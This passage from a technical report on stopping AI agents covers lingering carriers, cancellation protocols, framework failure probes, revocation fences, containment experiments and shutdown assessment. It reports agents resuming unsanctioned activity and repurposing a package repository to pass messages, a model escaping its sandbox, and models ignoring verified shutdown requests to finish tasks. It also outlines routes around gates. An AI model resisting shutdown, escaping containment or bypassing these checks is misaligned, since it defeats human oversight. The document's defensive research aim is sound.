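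Longer testing does not solve the problem for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs, whether there is one version or several. Aviation regulators, for example, expect critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. Using two redundant programs helps only if they fail independently, and proving that by testing would be just as impractical.

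A known shared item should have its own term in the calculation. Hauge and colleagues give the example of several shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire, probably because an overhaul had left air in the hydraulic unit that powered them all. They say that analysts should ideally model such a unit separately rather than count it as part of β. If the boiler's shared pressure tapping is blocked on one demand in 1,000, adding this to the 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for two channels at β = 10% gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³, more than three times the original figure. If a software fault will stop both logic units whenever a certain input arrives, the analyst has to start by estimating how often that input can arrive during a demand, and it is usually easier to correct the software than to justify the estimate.

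## What keeps acting after an AI agent is stopped

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, acts and observes the result, while the surrounding software turns its output into actions. Stopping an agent normally means ending that loop. By then the agent may have placed orders, started other programs and passed on its login details, all of which can still have effects after the loop ends. Similarly, the charge left in an airbag's capacitor can still set off the airbag after a mechanic disconnects the battery.

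In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, newly started agents resumed the unsanctioned activity after the experiments were ended.

### What outlives the agent

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for any object that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority, meaning its permission to act. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has worked for a week when a manager stops it on Friday afternoon. It could have left these carriers behind:

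| Carrier | Example | What would set it off after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Child agent | A second agent comparing suppliers | Nothing, because it is already running its own loop |
| Queued message | An order waiting for a program that places orders | That program reaches the message |
| Scheduled job | A reorder of paper every Monday | The clock |
| Webhook (a standing request for a message when something happens) | "Tell us when the printer is in stock", linked to a program that buys it | The supplier's message |
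| Delegated or cached credential | A copy of the agent's access token in another program | Any use by the program that holds it |
| Reservation | Ten laptops on hold | Another program confirms the purchase |
| Saved instructions | A note to "finish the laptop order" | A new agent reads the note |

A child agent may act visibly within seconds, but a webhook can go months without firing. An hour without activity after the stop is therefore weak evidence that nothing is left that can act.

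Saved instructions don't give an agent any permissions, so the note about the laptops is harmless until someone starts another agent that has access to the company's money. Deleting the first agent's credentials would not stop the new agent from acting on the note, because the new agent has its own.

Carriers can also create more carriers. If the child agent schedules a job on Saturday, a list the manager made on Friday won't include it.

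Shutting down everything the agent ever used would be simpler, but it could stop legitimate work. Zhu and Wang give the example of a remote worker program that serves two sources of authority. Deleting it to stop one agent would also halt the work that the other source had authorised.

### What the usual signals establish

The manager will probably see one of three signs that the agent has stopped: its process has ended, its access token no longer works, or a service has acknowledged a request to cancel.

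When a process exits, one program on one machine has stopped running, along with all its threads. This is good evidence that the program's local work has stopped, but it does not show whether the program had already sent work elsewhere.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools, handles ordinary requests and longer jobs differently. Under the core MCP draft, if an agent makes an ordinary request over a web connection and the connection drops, the server must treat this as a cancellation, so killing the agent's process also cancels its open requests. Longer jobs fall under an extension, *Tasks*, in which the server immediately returns a reference number and the agent checks on the job later. The extension advises agents to store these numbers so that they can resume checking after a crash, which means a task is built to outlive the process that requested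 it.

Revoking a token makes its issuer stop accepting it. Zhu and Wang point out that this may not affect other credentials derived from the token, services that have stored the result of an earlier check, or work that a service has already accepted. For example, if a supplier's system checks a token once an hour and the manager revokes it at a random moment, the system will keep accepting it for half an hour on average. An order that passed its check on Thursday may ship on Monday without being checked again.

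In MCP, cancellation is only a request to stop. For a task, the server must acknowledge the cancellation but need not stop the work. The task can still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and it can end as "completed" if the work finishes before the server stops it. For an ordinary request, the server should stop processing but may ignore the cancellation if the request cannot be cancelled.

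Both sets of rules also let the agent's side lose track of the outcome. The agent may delete its record of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. After cancelling an ordinary request, it should ignore any later reply, even though that reply could be the only notice that the purchase went through. These rules suit a client that no longer wants an answer much better than they suit an operator who needs to know what happened.

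A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that lets agents hand tasks to one another, has a similar cancel command. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the command, tells developers to expect no more updates on the task if the agent supports cancelling. Developers therefore can't tell from the lack of updates whether the work has stopped or is continuing unreported. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* also describes the command as cooperative, and adds that the agent may already have finished the task.

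The effect of any of these signals depends on timing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking access can't recall information that a recipient already has. A purchase request that times out is harder to deal with, because the purchase may or may not have gone through, and retrying it could buy a second item. Some tool calls can't be cancelled, and for these *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) recommends recording what someone must do about their effects.

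Even when all three signals are present, an agent's earlier actions can still take effect. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside service. The controller then receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase. When Zhu and Wang ran this kind of case in software, an action scheduled before the stop still took effect in both of the runs that relied on cancellation alone. Their tests involved no real outside services, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

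### Four failures in six frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and supplies controls such as cancellation, time limits and approval gates. An approval gate pauses the agent before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks.

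Khan's probes were very small programs that used ordinary functions in place of a language model's decisions, so they tested only the framework's own behaviour. Instead of taking an outside action, such as sending an email, a probe wrote an entry to a log. Khan defined in advance what would count as a failure, then compared the log with the time of the pause, cancellation or timeout.

| Framework | Sibling leak | Replay | Cancellation orphan | Timeout zombie |
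|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | No, but the late action still happened |

A sibling leak can occur when an agent takes two actions in the same step and only one has an approval gate. Suppose an agent handles a complaint by issuing a refund, which needs approval, and emailing the customer that the money is on its way. The gate holds the refund, but the email goes out while the manager is still deciding. If she rejects the refund, the customer has already received a false promise. Sibling leaks occurred in all five frameworks that had an approval gate.

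To test which actions still run when a gate pauses a workflow, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one gate. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. The 363 actions after the gate on its own branch did not run, nor did the 331 actions on other branches that were due in later steps. LangGraph therefore pauses only after finishing the current step. A faster decision at the gate would not stop the other actions in that step, because they finish before anyone can respond.

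Whether this is a defect depends on what an approval gate is supposed to stop. Frameworks run branches in parallel to save time, and a developer may not want one pending approval to freeze unrelated work. But LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which a reader could easily take to mean the whole run. Khan calls the problem a mismatch between what the controls imply and what they do, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

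Restarting an agent can replay actions it has already taken. If a LangGraph step charges a card and then asks for approval, LangGraph reruns the step from the beginning once the approval arrives and charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation includes a warning about this. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid the problem by keeping a record of completed work.

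A cancellation orphan is an action that takes effect after the framework has reported the run as cancelled. In the Python frameworks, orphans occurred when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. Cancelling stopped the code waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. In the three frameworks where Khan also ran the tool without a separate thread, cancellation worked. An operator cancelling a run would not know whether the tool was on a separate thread. Ending the whole process would prevent the orphaned action, provided the thread had not yet sent its request.

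A timeout zombie is the same failure after a time limit. The framework reports that time has run out, but the action still happens. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one using the programming language's own features, which makes those two results weaker evidence about the frameworks themselves. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished, which avoids a false report but doesn't prevent the action. The OpenAI Agents SDK has the safest approach because it doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt.

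Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each completed piece of work so that a program can recover from a crash. It prevented the replay failure, but the other three still occurred. Temporal is not documented to pause parallel work while waiting for approval, so Khan does not consider the sibling result a fault in Temporal. Cancellation is also documented as cooperative. A tool that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, while one that did not report progress still acted.

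The probes are strong evidence that these failures exist in the versions tested, because they are simple programs that gave the same results in at least three computing environments. They don't measure how often the failures happen, since Khan wrote each probe to create the conditions for one. They also cover only work that the framework itself runs, so they would not detect a webhook at a supplier or a token copied to another company.

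### How often models create the conditions

A sibling leak can happen only when an agent takes several actions at once, so Khan measured how often real models do this. In the main experiment, four models each made 300 runs across three tasks that Khan had written. An action leaked during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent.

The leak rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o leaked in 133 of its 300 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26 and deepseek-chat in none. The tasks also favoured a leak, because Khan selected the ones that produced it from a set of ten. Across all ten tasks, GPT-4o produced the triggering plan in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. In the main experiment, the action leaked whenever a model produced that plan, so the 18 per cent average depends entirely on the choice of models and tasks.

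The way Khan connected the models to LangGraph is a more serious limitation. In the plans that counted, the model requested one consequential action, such as a transfer, along with one or more harmless lookups. The test program ran a fixed workflow with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. A developer would more naturally put the approval directly before the transfer, on the same branch. The transfer would have waited, as the actions after the approval pause did in the 1,000 random workflows, and only the lookups would have run during the pause. The 215 leaks therefore show that models often request actions in parallel and that LangGraph will run a consequential action during the pause if it is on a separate branch, but not that 18 per cent of properly gated transfers would run before approval.

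Khan also used τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service that other researchers wrote. GPT-4o and Claude used tools in 431 turns, and in 71 of these requested an action that would need approval. None of the 71 turns combined such an action with a harmless lookup, the pattern Khan had counted in the main experiment. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, or somewhat higher because turns within one conversation are not independent.

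More dangerously, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns of this kind, which Claude never did. If only one of the actions has a gate, the others will go ahead during the pause. When Khan wrote five tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks may be common, since 39 per cent of the retail tasks in τ-bench and 30 per cent of the airline tasks require at least two consequential actions. But models do not always request both actions together when a task needs two, and newer models may behave differently.

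Khan argues that a rare failure still deserves a safeguard if the action is irreversible, and cites functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 in support. This is reasonable when the safeguard is easy to add. However, under those standards, risk depends on how often a hazard arises as well as how severe it is, and nobody can yet say how often these hazards arise for agents in everyday use.

### Thirteen public incidents

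Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers to see whether users had met these failures, and found 13 direct reports from outside users: six of replay, two of cancellation and five related to parallel approvals. The reports came from the trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex.

In the replay and cancellation reports, one user's agent restarted from the beginning when it should have resumed, and another user's workflow ran to completion after being cancelled. The five reports on parallel approvals are weaker evidence for the sibling leak, because they describe LangGraph mishandling several pending approvals at once, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding.

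Thirteen reports are enough to show that replay and cancellation failures happen outside a researcher's test programs. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many failures went unreported. We also can't use them to rank the frameworks. There were no direct reports for CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK, yet the probes produced a cancellation orphan in both. LangGraph has the largest tracker of the six, so it would have more reports even if all the frameworks were equally reliable.

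Khan classified the reports himself and wrote the external gate that the preprint proposes as a remedy, so independent checks would be valuable. He says that LangGraph's maintainers have merged a partial fix for approvals and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but that the general problem remains open as a requested improvement. He also says that several developers reproduced a separate LangGraph fault he reported, in which a crash at the wrong moment makes the agent repeat an action. Those reproductions support his work on replay but do not test the sibling leak. The probes for the leak need neither a model nor a paid account, so developers can run them on any new release before relying on its approval gate.

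## Designing a stop that closes an AI agent's routes

Ending an agent's loop leaves its queued jobs, timers and copied credentials able to act. A dependable stop has to deal with those too, including any that nobody knows about. For the purchasing agent that a manager stopped on a Friday, the work would go in this order:

1. From the agent's first day, record every piece of work it starts or hands to another program, along with the authority behind that work.
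2. At the stop, withdraw the authority to start or delegate anything more.
3. Put a fence at each point where an effect takes place. A fence is a barrier that refuses any action under the withdrawn authority.
4. Cancel the work in transit, and find out what happened to anything that was too late to cancel.
5. Have a separate verifier look for whatever remains.

Step 2 keeps the list from growing, because a child agent can no longer schedule new jobs on Saturday. It does not stop an order that entered the queue on Thursday, because the permission is already attached to that order.

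Fences come before cancellation because a cancellation can arrive too late. If the order reaches the supplier even a second before the cancellation does, the purchase goes ahead unless a fence at the point of purchase blocks it. A fence also works against carriers that are missing from the record. The company may not know every job its agent scheduled, but it can probably list the places where money leaves its accounts. Lifting the control heads off the Idaho cylinders would also have worked against unrecorded carriers.

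### A gate outside the framework

After finding that agent frameworks' own stop controls let actions through, Khan built SoundGate, a small external program. Every tool must submit an action to SoundGate before carrying it out. SoundGate holds each action until a person approves or rejects it, and discards rejected actions. It also refuses duplicate actions after a restart and any further actions from a cancelled run. Each rule addresses one of the failures in Khan's probes.

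The check has to be close to the point where the action takes effect. Khan counts an action as done at its commit point, after which the tool cannot take it back. For an email, that is the moment the tool hands it over for delivery. If the check comes earlier, something else can trigger the action between the check and the commit point, as the stray pulses did in the Idaho panel.

SoundGate blocked every violation the probes had produced in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each action. In retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, it refused none of the agent's legitimate changes. Khan designed both the probes and the gate, so it is unsurprising that the gate blocked the probes' violations. He also used proof tools on a model of the gate's decision rules, then compared the model with the program over 12 million operations and found no difference. This is good evidence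 that the gate decides correctly about the actions it receives, but it does not show that every action reaches the gate.

### Withdrawing one of a worker's two authorities

A stop is harder to design when one program works for several authorities. Suppose the worker program that places orders serves both the office (authority A) and the warehouse (authority B). The purchasing agent acts for the office. Before the manager withdraws authority A, the agent reserves ten laptops with a supplier and puts an order for them in the queue. The order stays in the queue after the agent's process exits and its token stops working.

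Deleting the worker would also halt the warehouse's orders, while leaving it alone would let the laptops through, perhaps under the warehouse's permission. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that avoids both outcomes:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of A, say version 7, and moves the counter to version 8. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate authority under A7.
2. The controller looks up which authority each piece of work actually relies on. The laptop order relies on A7, and the warehouse's orders rely on B.
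3. Every system where an effect can take place installs a fence against A7.
4. The controller matches each message sent under A7 with exactly one outcome: accepted, refused by a fence, or expired.
5. Each system signs a statement of what it found, up to a stated point in its own log.
6. The verifier combines these statements into a verdict.

On Saturday the worker picks up the laptop order and presents it under A7. The fence rejects it, and the worker moves on to the warehouse's next order.

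The fences go up at different times, so a supplier may accept an order after step 1 but before its own fence is in place. The protocol does not treat such an order as blocked, but it requires the supplier's system to issue a receipt showing that it accepted the order before the fence went up. Without these receipts, the manager could not tell whether a purchase was accepted just before the fence went up or got past it.

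Step 4 is necessary because two systems can each correctly report that they have nothing pending while a message is travelling between them. The queue may check its outgoing messages just before it sends one, and the supplier may check its incoming messages just before that one arrives. Each message has its own identifier because comparing totals could miss a lost message if another was duplicated.

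The laptop order can continue under B only if B alone could have authorised it, and the worker then needs a fresh authorisation from B for exactly that order. If company rules require both departments to approve laptops, the order has no valid authority left. This prevents the worker from using the warehouse's permission as an excuse to continue the order. But the protocol only withdraws an authority, so a manager who wants no laptops at all has to cancel the order itself.

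### Three verdicts

The verifier can reach one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed system has its fence, and the controller has accounted for all work and messages under A7 | The supplier's fence refused the order, and no other A7 work remains |
| Not quiescent | Something under A7 can still act, or has acted after a fence went up | The order is still in the queue |
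| Indeterminate | No known live work, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The supplier does not answer |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, so if the order is still in the queue and the supplier does not answer, the verdict is "not quiescent". Waiting or retrying cannot change either negative verdict to "quiescent".

"Quiescent" here means only that A7 can no longer cause a new effect at any of the listed systems. The worker may still be handling the warehouse's orders, and a purchase that the supplier accepted before its fence went up still stands.

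Under this strict rule, a supplier that stays offline can block a positive verdict indefinitely. The manager must then contain the risk another way, for example by asking the bank to block the card that the supplier would charge.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases in software. To isolate the effect of the fence, they had the worker schedule an action, then varied only what the controller did next. The late action succeeded after cancellation alone, and also in the one run where the controller retired the authority without installing a fence. When the controller retired the authority and installed the fence, the fence blocked the action in both runs. It also blocked the action after a restart, and when a second process was working from an old copy of the ledger.

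All 17 cases produced the expected result, and none with known live work or missing evidence received a "quiescent" verdict. A separately written checker produced the same 17 results. It also rejected 44 altered records even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated their checksums to match, so it must have checked the content.

These results show that the software follows the protocol in cases its designers thought of. The broader claim, that the verifier never wrongly declares a system quiescent, rests on a mathematical proof. The proof assumes, among other things, that the list of systems is complete and that each system reports accurately.

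### How much to stop

Withdrawing an authority is suitable when someone should no longer have permission. Sometimes every agent's permission is valid, but one agent has produced bad data that others have used. The operator must then choose whether to stop that agent, the whole team, or only the branches that the data reached.

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and sent commands to a desk lamp. A third agent operated two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule.

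The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule. Once the assistant read it, the bad entry stayed in its memory and affected every later answer. An alert identified the faulty schedule either early, before the assistant read it, or late, 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. The table gives post-alert averages over five runs, with the early alert first in each cell.

| What the operator stops | Lamp commands based on bad data | Answers based on bad data | Correct answers | Commands from the unaffected agent |
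|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| The faulty schedule at its source | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| The faulty agent's whole team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| All device commands | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Every affected task (Airlock's full quarantine) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Selected routes to the lamp (Airlock's optimized cut) | 0 / 0 | 36 / 33 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

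Stopping the source was the best choice before the assistant had read the schedule and useless afterwards. Most of the harm came after the late alert. In a typical run without containment, 7 bad lamp commands had gone out before the alert and 13 more followed, starting 7.6 seconds after it. Cancelling queued commands would have done little, because the assistant had not yet issued the rest.

The table shows little advantage for selective stopping over stopping the team. At the late alert, full quarantine and the team stop gave identical results because both shut down the assistant. At the early alert, full quarantine averaged 9 correct answers only because it blocked the schedule in time in one run out of five. The optimized cut kept the assistant answering, but nearly all of its answers drew on the bad schedule. Whether those answers count as a service depends on what users do with them.

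Selective stopping did better in a second experiment, in which language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The researchers planted a false booking and repeated the test with six combinations of models. After the alert, neither Airlock method let through any wrong lamp command or announcement. When the false booking entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The optimized cut let the assistant answer five correctly, because only one question concerned the affected room.

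A team stop also fails when bad data crosses from one team to another. In 54 runs of simulated office workflows with seven agents, the team stop prevented all further harm in only 15. Both Airlock methods did so in all 54, as did stopping every task downstream of the source. But stopping every downstream task typically kept only 38 per cent of the healthy work at risk, while full quarantine kept 83 per cent and the optimized cut kept all of it.

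The stop commands built into existing software force a similar choice. Under the A2A protocol, cancelling the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs, while cancelling every task prevented it in all 42 but saved none of the work at risk. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint in LangGraph was clean in all 18 runs, but it repeated 25 outside actions. Repeating a payment would be a new fault, though repeating a command to a lamp hardly matters.

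### Start wide, then narrow

Identifying which branches the data reached takes time, and the agents keep working in the meantime. Airlock's optimized cut therefore begins with temporary holds that may be wider than necessary. It releases the unneeded holds only after each site has confirmed its holds and the controller has received the site's log up to that moment.

The early holds must cover everything the bad data could still reach, including agents that have not yet received it. In a model of the protocol, Zhan and colleagues found no leaks in 400 runs with this condition and 31 leaks without it. In most of the real smart-home runs, the controller confirmed containment within about half a second.

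In the main experiments, the controller received an alert that correctly named the source of the fault. When the alert named only a downstream symptom, 27 of 36 runs were clean, but none of the nine runs in which the fault had also fed other branches were clean. A real alert may well name a symptom, because people tend to notice a wrong lamp before a wrong schedule.

The record of delegated work can also fall behind. In a stress test with 63 agents, log entries typically reached the central controller 30 to 90 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean, but the controller reported "indeterminate" rather than success. A company with many agents would have to split the record among several controllers or accept a broader, less selective stop.

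### Work that starts because the agent stopped

Some programs wait for a regular signal from an agent and start a task when the signal stops. This is useful for restarting a crashed service, for example. But it also means that killing the agent can trigger the activity the operator wanted to prevent, as cutting power to the Idaho panel did.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a design called coordinated shutdown for agents under test. A shutdown controller records what each agent has started, delegated or scheduled. When a stopping condition arises, the controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules, revoke access and disable saved instructions that could restart the work. Before stopping the agent, it must disable any task set to run when a signal is lost. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over first.

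If the agent needs its credential to send the signal, withdrawing the credential would trigger the waiting task, as killing the process would, so the controller has to disable the task before step 2 of the procedure. Cutting the agent's network connection could also trigger the task if it runs on another machine.

If the record does not list the waiting task, the fences are the only remaining defence. They will block the task's actions if it uses the withdrawn authority, but not if it has its own credential. A company can reduce this risk by refusing to start any such task unless someone has registered it with the controller.

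After the shutdown, an independent verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Lu points out that this is much easier than doing the agent's work, since a program can check whether a process is running without understanding what it was for. The verifier should query the machines and queues directly, because if it only reads the controller's record, it will miss any jobs the controller missed. In an emergency, Lu would stop the activity first and verify afterwards.

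Lu's article describes a design but reports no tests of it. Lu acknowledges that an incomplete record makes it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

### What the stop must not share with the agent

A stop is a second channel only if the agent's failure cannot disable it. Four things the agent and the stop may share need particular attention, and the first is the host, the machine the agent runs on. An agent that fills the host's memory can freeze a gate running there, and an agent that can run commands may be able to end the gate's process. Running the gate as a separate program protects it from faults in the agent framework but not from a failure of the whole machine.

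The agent must not hold the credentials that control the stop. Otherwise it could approve its own actions, restore its own permissions or edit the record of what it started. It should not hold the credentials needed to carry out the final action either. In Airlock, agents have no device passwords. They send each request to a local program that holds the passwords and checks for a stop immediately before acting.

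Stop commands also need a control service that the agents cannot overload. In pilot runs of Airlock, 99 per cent of control commands took effect within about a third of a second. In the main runs, bursts of traffic raised that time to 2.3 seconds at the busiest site. This was quick enough to stop a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds, but not a payment due in one second. A separate connection for stop commands, or at least priority over ordinary messages, would help.

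The last item is the agent's own consent. A shutdown request written into a conversation works only if the model complies. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recorded programming sessions and noted how seven models replied. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. In 63,000 tests across three sets of tasks, they failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of the time.

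Non-compliance rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent on any set of tasks, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on one of them. In the sessions from real developers, 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. Replies from some models gave finishing the task first as the reason.

Without the signature check, the models complied much less in most cases. On the same set of tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid a false shutdown request in a file that the agent had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, and Qwen stopped for none. A stop that relies on the agent's consent can therefore fail when it is needed, and outsiders may also be able to trigger it.

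Even the best of these rates would not make an agent's consent an independent channel. The rates come from agents doing ordinary programming work, but an operator is most likely to need a stop when an agent is confused or following someone else's instructions. Either condition could also make the agent ignore a request to stop. A second model that decides when to stop the first has a related weakness, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

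The experiment also counted a reply as compliant if the model chose to terminate, without checking that any process had ended. It did not test whether an agent would try to prevent anyone from making the request. Asking the agent to stop is still useful because it may save its work and close its files properly, but the fences should go up whatever it answers.

### What complete mediation leaves out

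Every gate and fence described here depends on complete mediation, which means that every action with an outside effect passes through the checkpoint. A gate cannot stop an action that takes a route around it.

Testers can check the condition by trying to break it. They try three things from each machine the agent can use: reaching the payment provider directly, using an old copy of a credential, and passing an order through a program that has its own access to money. Each attempt should fail. They need to repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool or a supplier. Zhu and Wang likewise require a new withdrawal and fresh evidence if the list of systems changes.

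Another test compares the gate's log with an independent record of what happened, as Zhan and colleagues did for the lamps in the meeting-room experiment. All 1,870 changes in the lamps' recorded state matched a command in the gate's log, and none of the 704 commands that the gate had held back switched a lamp. By the 3/n rule, at most about 0.16 per cent of changes could be bypassing the gate. This limit covers only the routes used in those runs, because a bypass is a particular route and not a random fault. A company could compare its bank statements with its payment gate's log in the same way.

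Direct network connections are the easiest to block, because the operating system can force all of an agent's network traffic through the gate. Khan's gate works this way, but it does not cover shared files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine unless the owner adds further restrictions. For example, an agent could save an invoice in a folder from which the accounting program pays every night. The accounting program would then make the payment under its own authority, without going through the agent's gate.

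Agents can also use systems that nobody had thought of as routes. According to Zhan and colleagues, the agents in the July 2026 incident used their legitimate credentials to turn a shared package repository, a store of software components, into a message board. A gate that covered only emails and payments would have let all of those messages through.

Outside providers also limit what a stop can do, because some offer no way for the company to check on an order, block future ones or set an expiry date. Zhu and Wang show that nobody can reach a reliable verdict about such a provider from outside, because a supplier with a purchase waiting and a supplier with none can look exactly the same. The correct verdict is therefore "indeterminate". The company can still protect itself on its own side, for example by paying only with a card that it can block. Once the card is blocked, the supplier might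 still ship the laptops and send a bill, but the agent's order could no longer take money from the account.

A fence also cannot reverse what an agent did before the fence went up. Once the agent has sent confidential data to another company or changed that company's systems, no shutdown on the sender's side is guaranteed to undo it. Even inside the smart home, where Airlock controlled every device, the assistant gave no correct answers in any of the 55 runs with a late alert, because the bad schedule was already in its memory. Repairing the assistant requires restoring or clearing that memory.

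Some effects can be reversed, but reversing them is a new action that needs its own permission. If the supplier accepted the laptop order before the fence went up, someone has to arrange a return. The purchasing agent cannot do it under A7, because the fence would block the return too.

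## Judging whether a shutdown design is adequate

An assessor must accept or reject a shutdown design, usually one that someone else built. The assessor may work for a regulator, an insurer or the owner. The designer should supply eight pieces of evidence, and a serious failure on any one is enough to reject the design.

| Evidence | What it should contain | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
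| Safe state | The state the stop must reach for each hazard, and the time allowed | "Off", with no word on the furnace that loses cooling or the half-finished payment |
| Route list | Every route of power or command to the actuator, and the means of closing each | A route whose only barrier is a setting that a stray signal can bypass |
| Check of the installed system | A wire count, or attempts to get round the gate, by someone who did not build it | Any unexplained wire, credential or connection, even a harmless one |
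| Tests in degraded conditions | Results with failing power, hot equipment, a lost network or an overloaded controller | Any unwanted action, or too few clean tests to support the claimed rate |
| Shared causes | A dependency table, with an estimate for each cause that remains | A calculation that assumes independence without showing it |
| Bypass record | Each bypass, its method, its expiry date and who restored the function | A bypass on site that is missing from the record |
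| Timed drill | The time from the first alarm to the last outside effect, with an ordinary shift | A clock that stopped when someone sent the command |
| Residual routes | Routes that stay open, the harm they could do, and who accepted them | An empty list |

An empty list of residual routes is probably incomplete, because almost every real system has at least one, such as an outside supplier that offers no way to block an order. When the only problem is missing evidence, the assessor should withhold approval but not declare the design unsafe, much as Zhu and Wang's verifier returns "indeterminate".

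### Is the route list complete?

Nobody can prove that a list of hidden routes is complete, but an assessor can get a rough idea of how much is missing. Two analysts search the design separately and then compare lists. If the first finds a routes, the second finds b, and m routes appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ ab/m

Suppose the first analyst finds 12 routes, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one route is probably still missing. If only 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and they would have found only 18.

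The formula assumes that the analysts search independently and that every route is equally easy to find. Two people with the same training and the same drawings tend to miss the same routes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A good result is therefore only weak support for the list, although a poor result is still a good reason to reject it.

For an AI agent, the assessor can also plant harmless carriers before a shutdown, such as a timer that would write one line to a log. If the assessor plants 20 carriers and the operators find them all, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the operators miss no more than 14 per cent of such carriers. The planted carriers should include unfamiliar kinds, since the operators will easily find the kinds they already search for.

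### What the clock should measure

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

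In November the company announced a central stop system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes as able to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case.
2. The job attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
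3. The inference engine, which runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. When a person or a monitor stops the job, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output for it.

The engine is outside the job, so the stop does not depend on the job responding. Output also stops if Control Room goes down, which makes this a de-energise-to-trip design. The 35 seconds come from a cache of recent permissions.

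An assessor would still want a measurement that starts earlier and ends later. The 35 seconds run from when Control Room receives the instruction to when model output ends. In September, much of the delay may have come before anyone decided to give the instruction. The job's own code also keeps running after model output ends, and it could still send a message the model had already written unless something else blocks it. The assessor should also try to restart a stopped job under a new identifier, since the job itself requests one.

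A useful drill therefore begins with an unannounced alarm and ends only when the last planted carrier has had time to act. Recording the times for detection, decision, command and effect separately shows which stage needs work. In the September incident, the staff spent two hours deciding whether to use the switch, so a faster switch alone would barely have shortened the incident.

### The Therac-25

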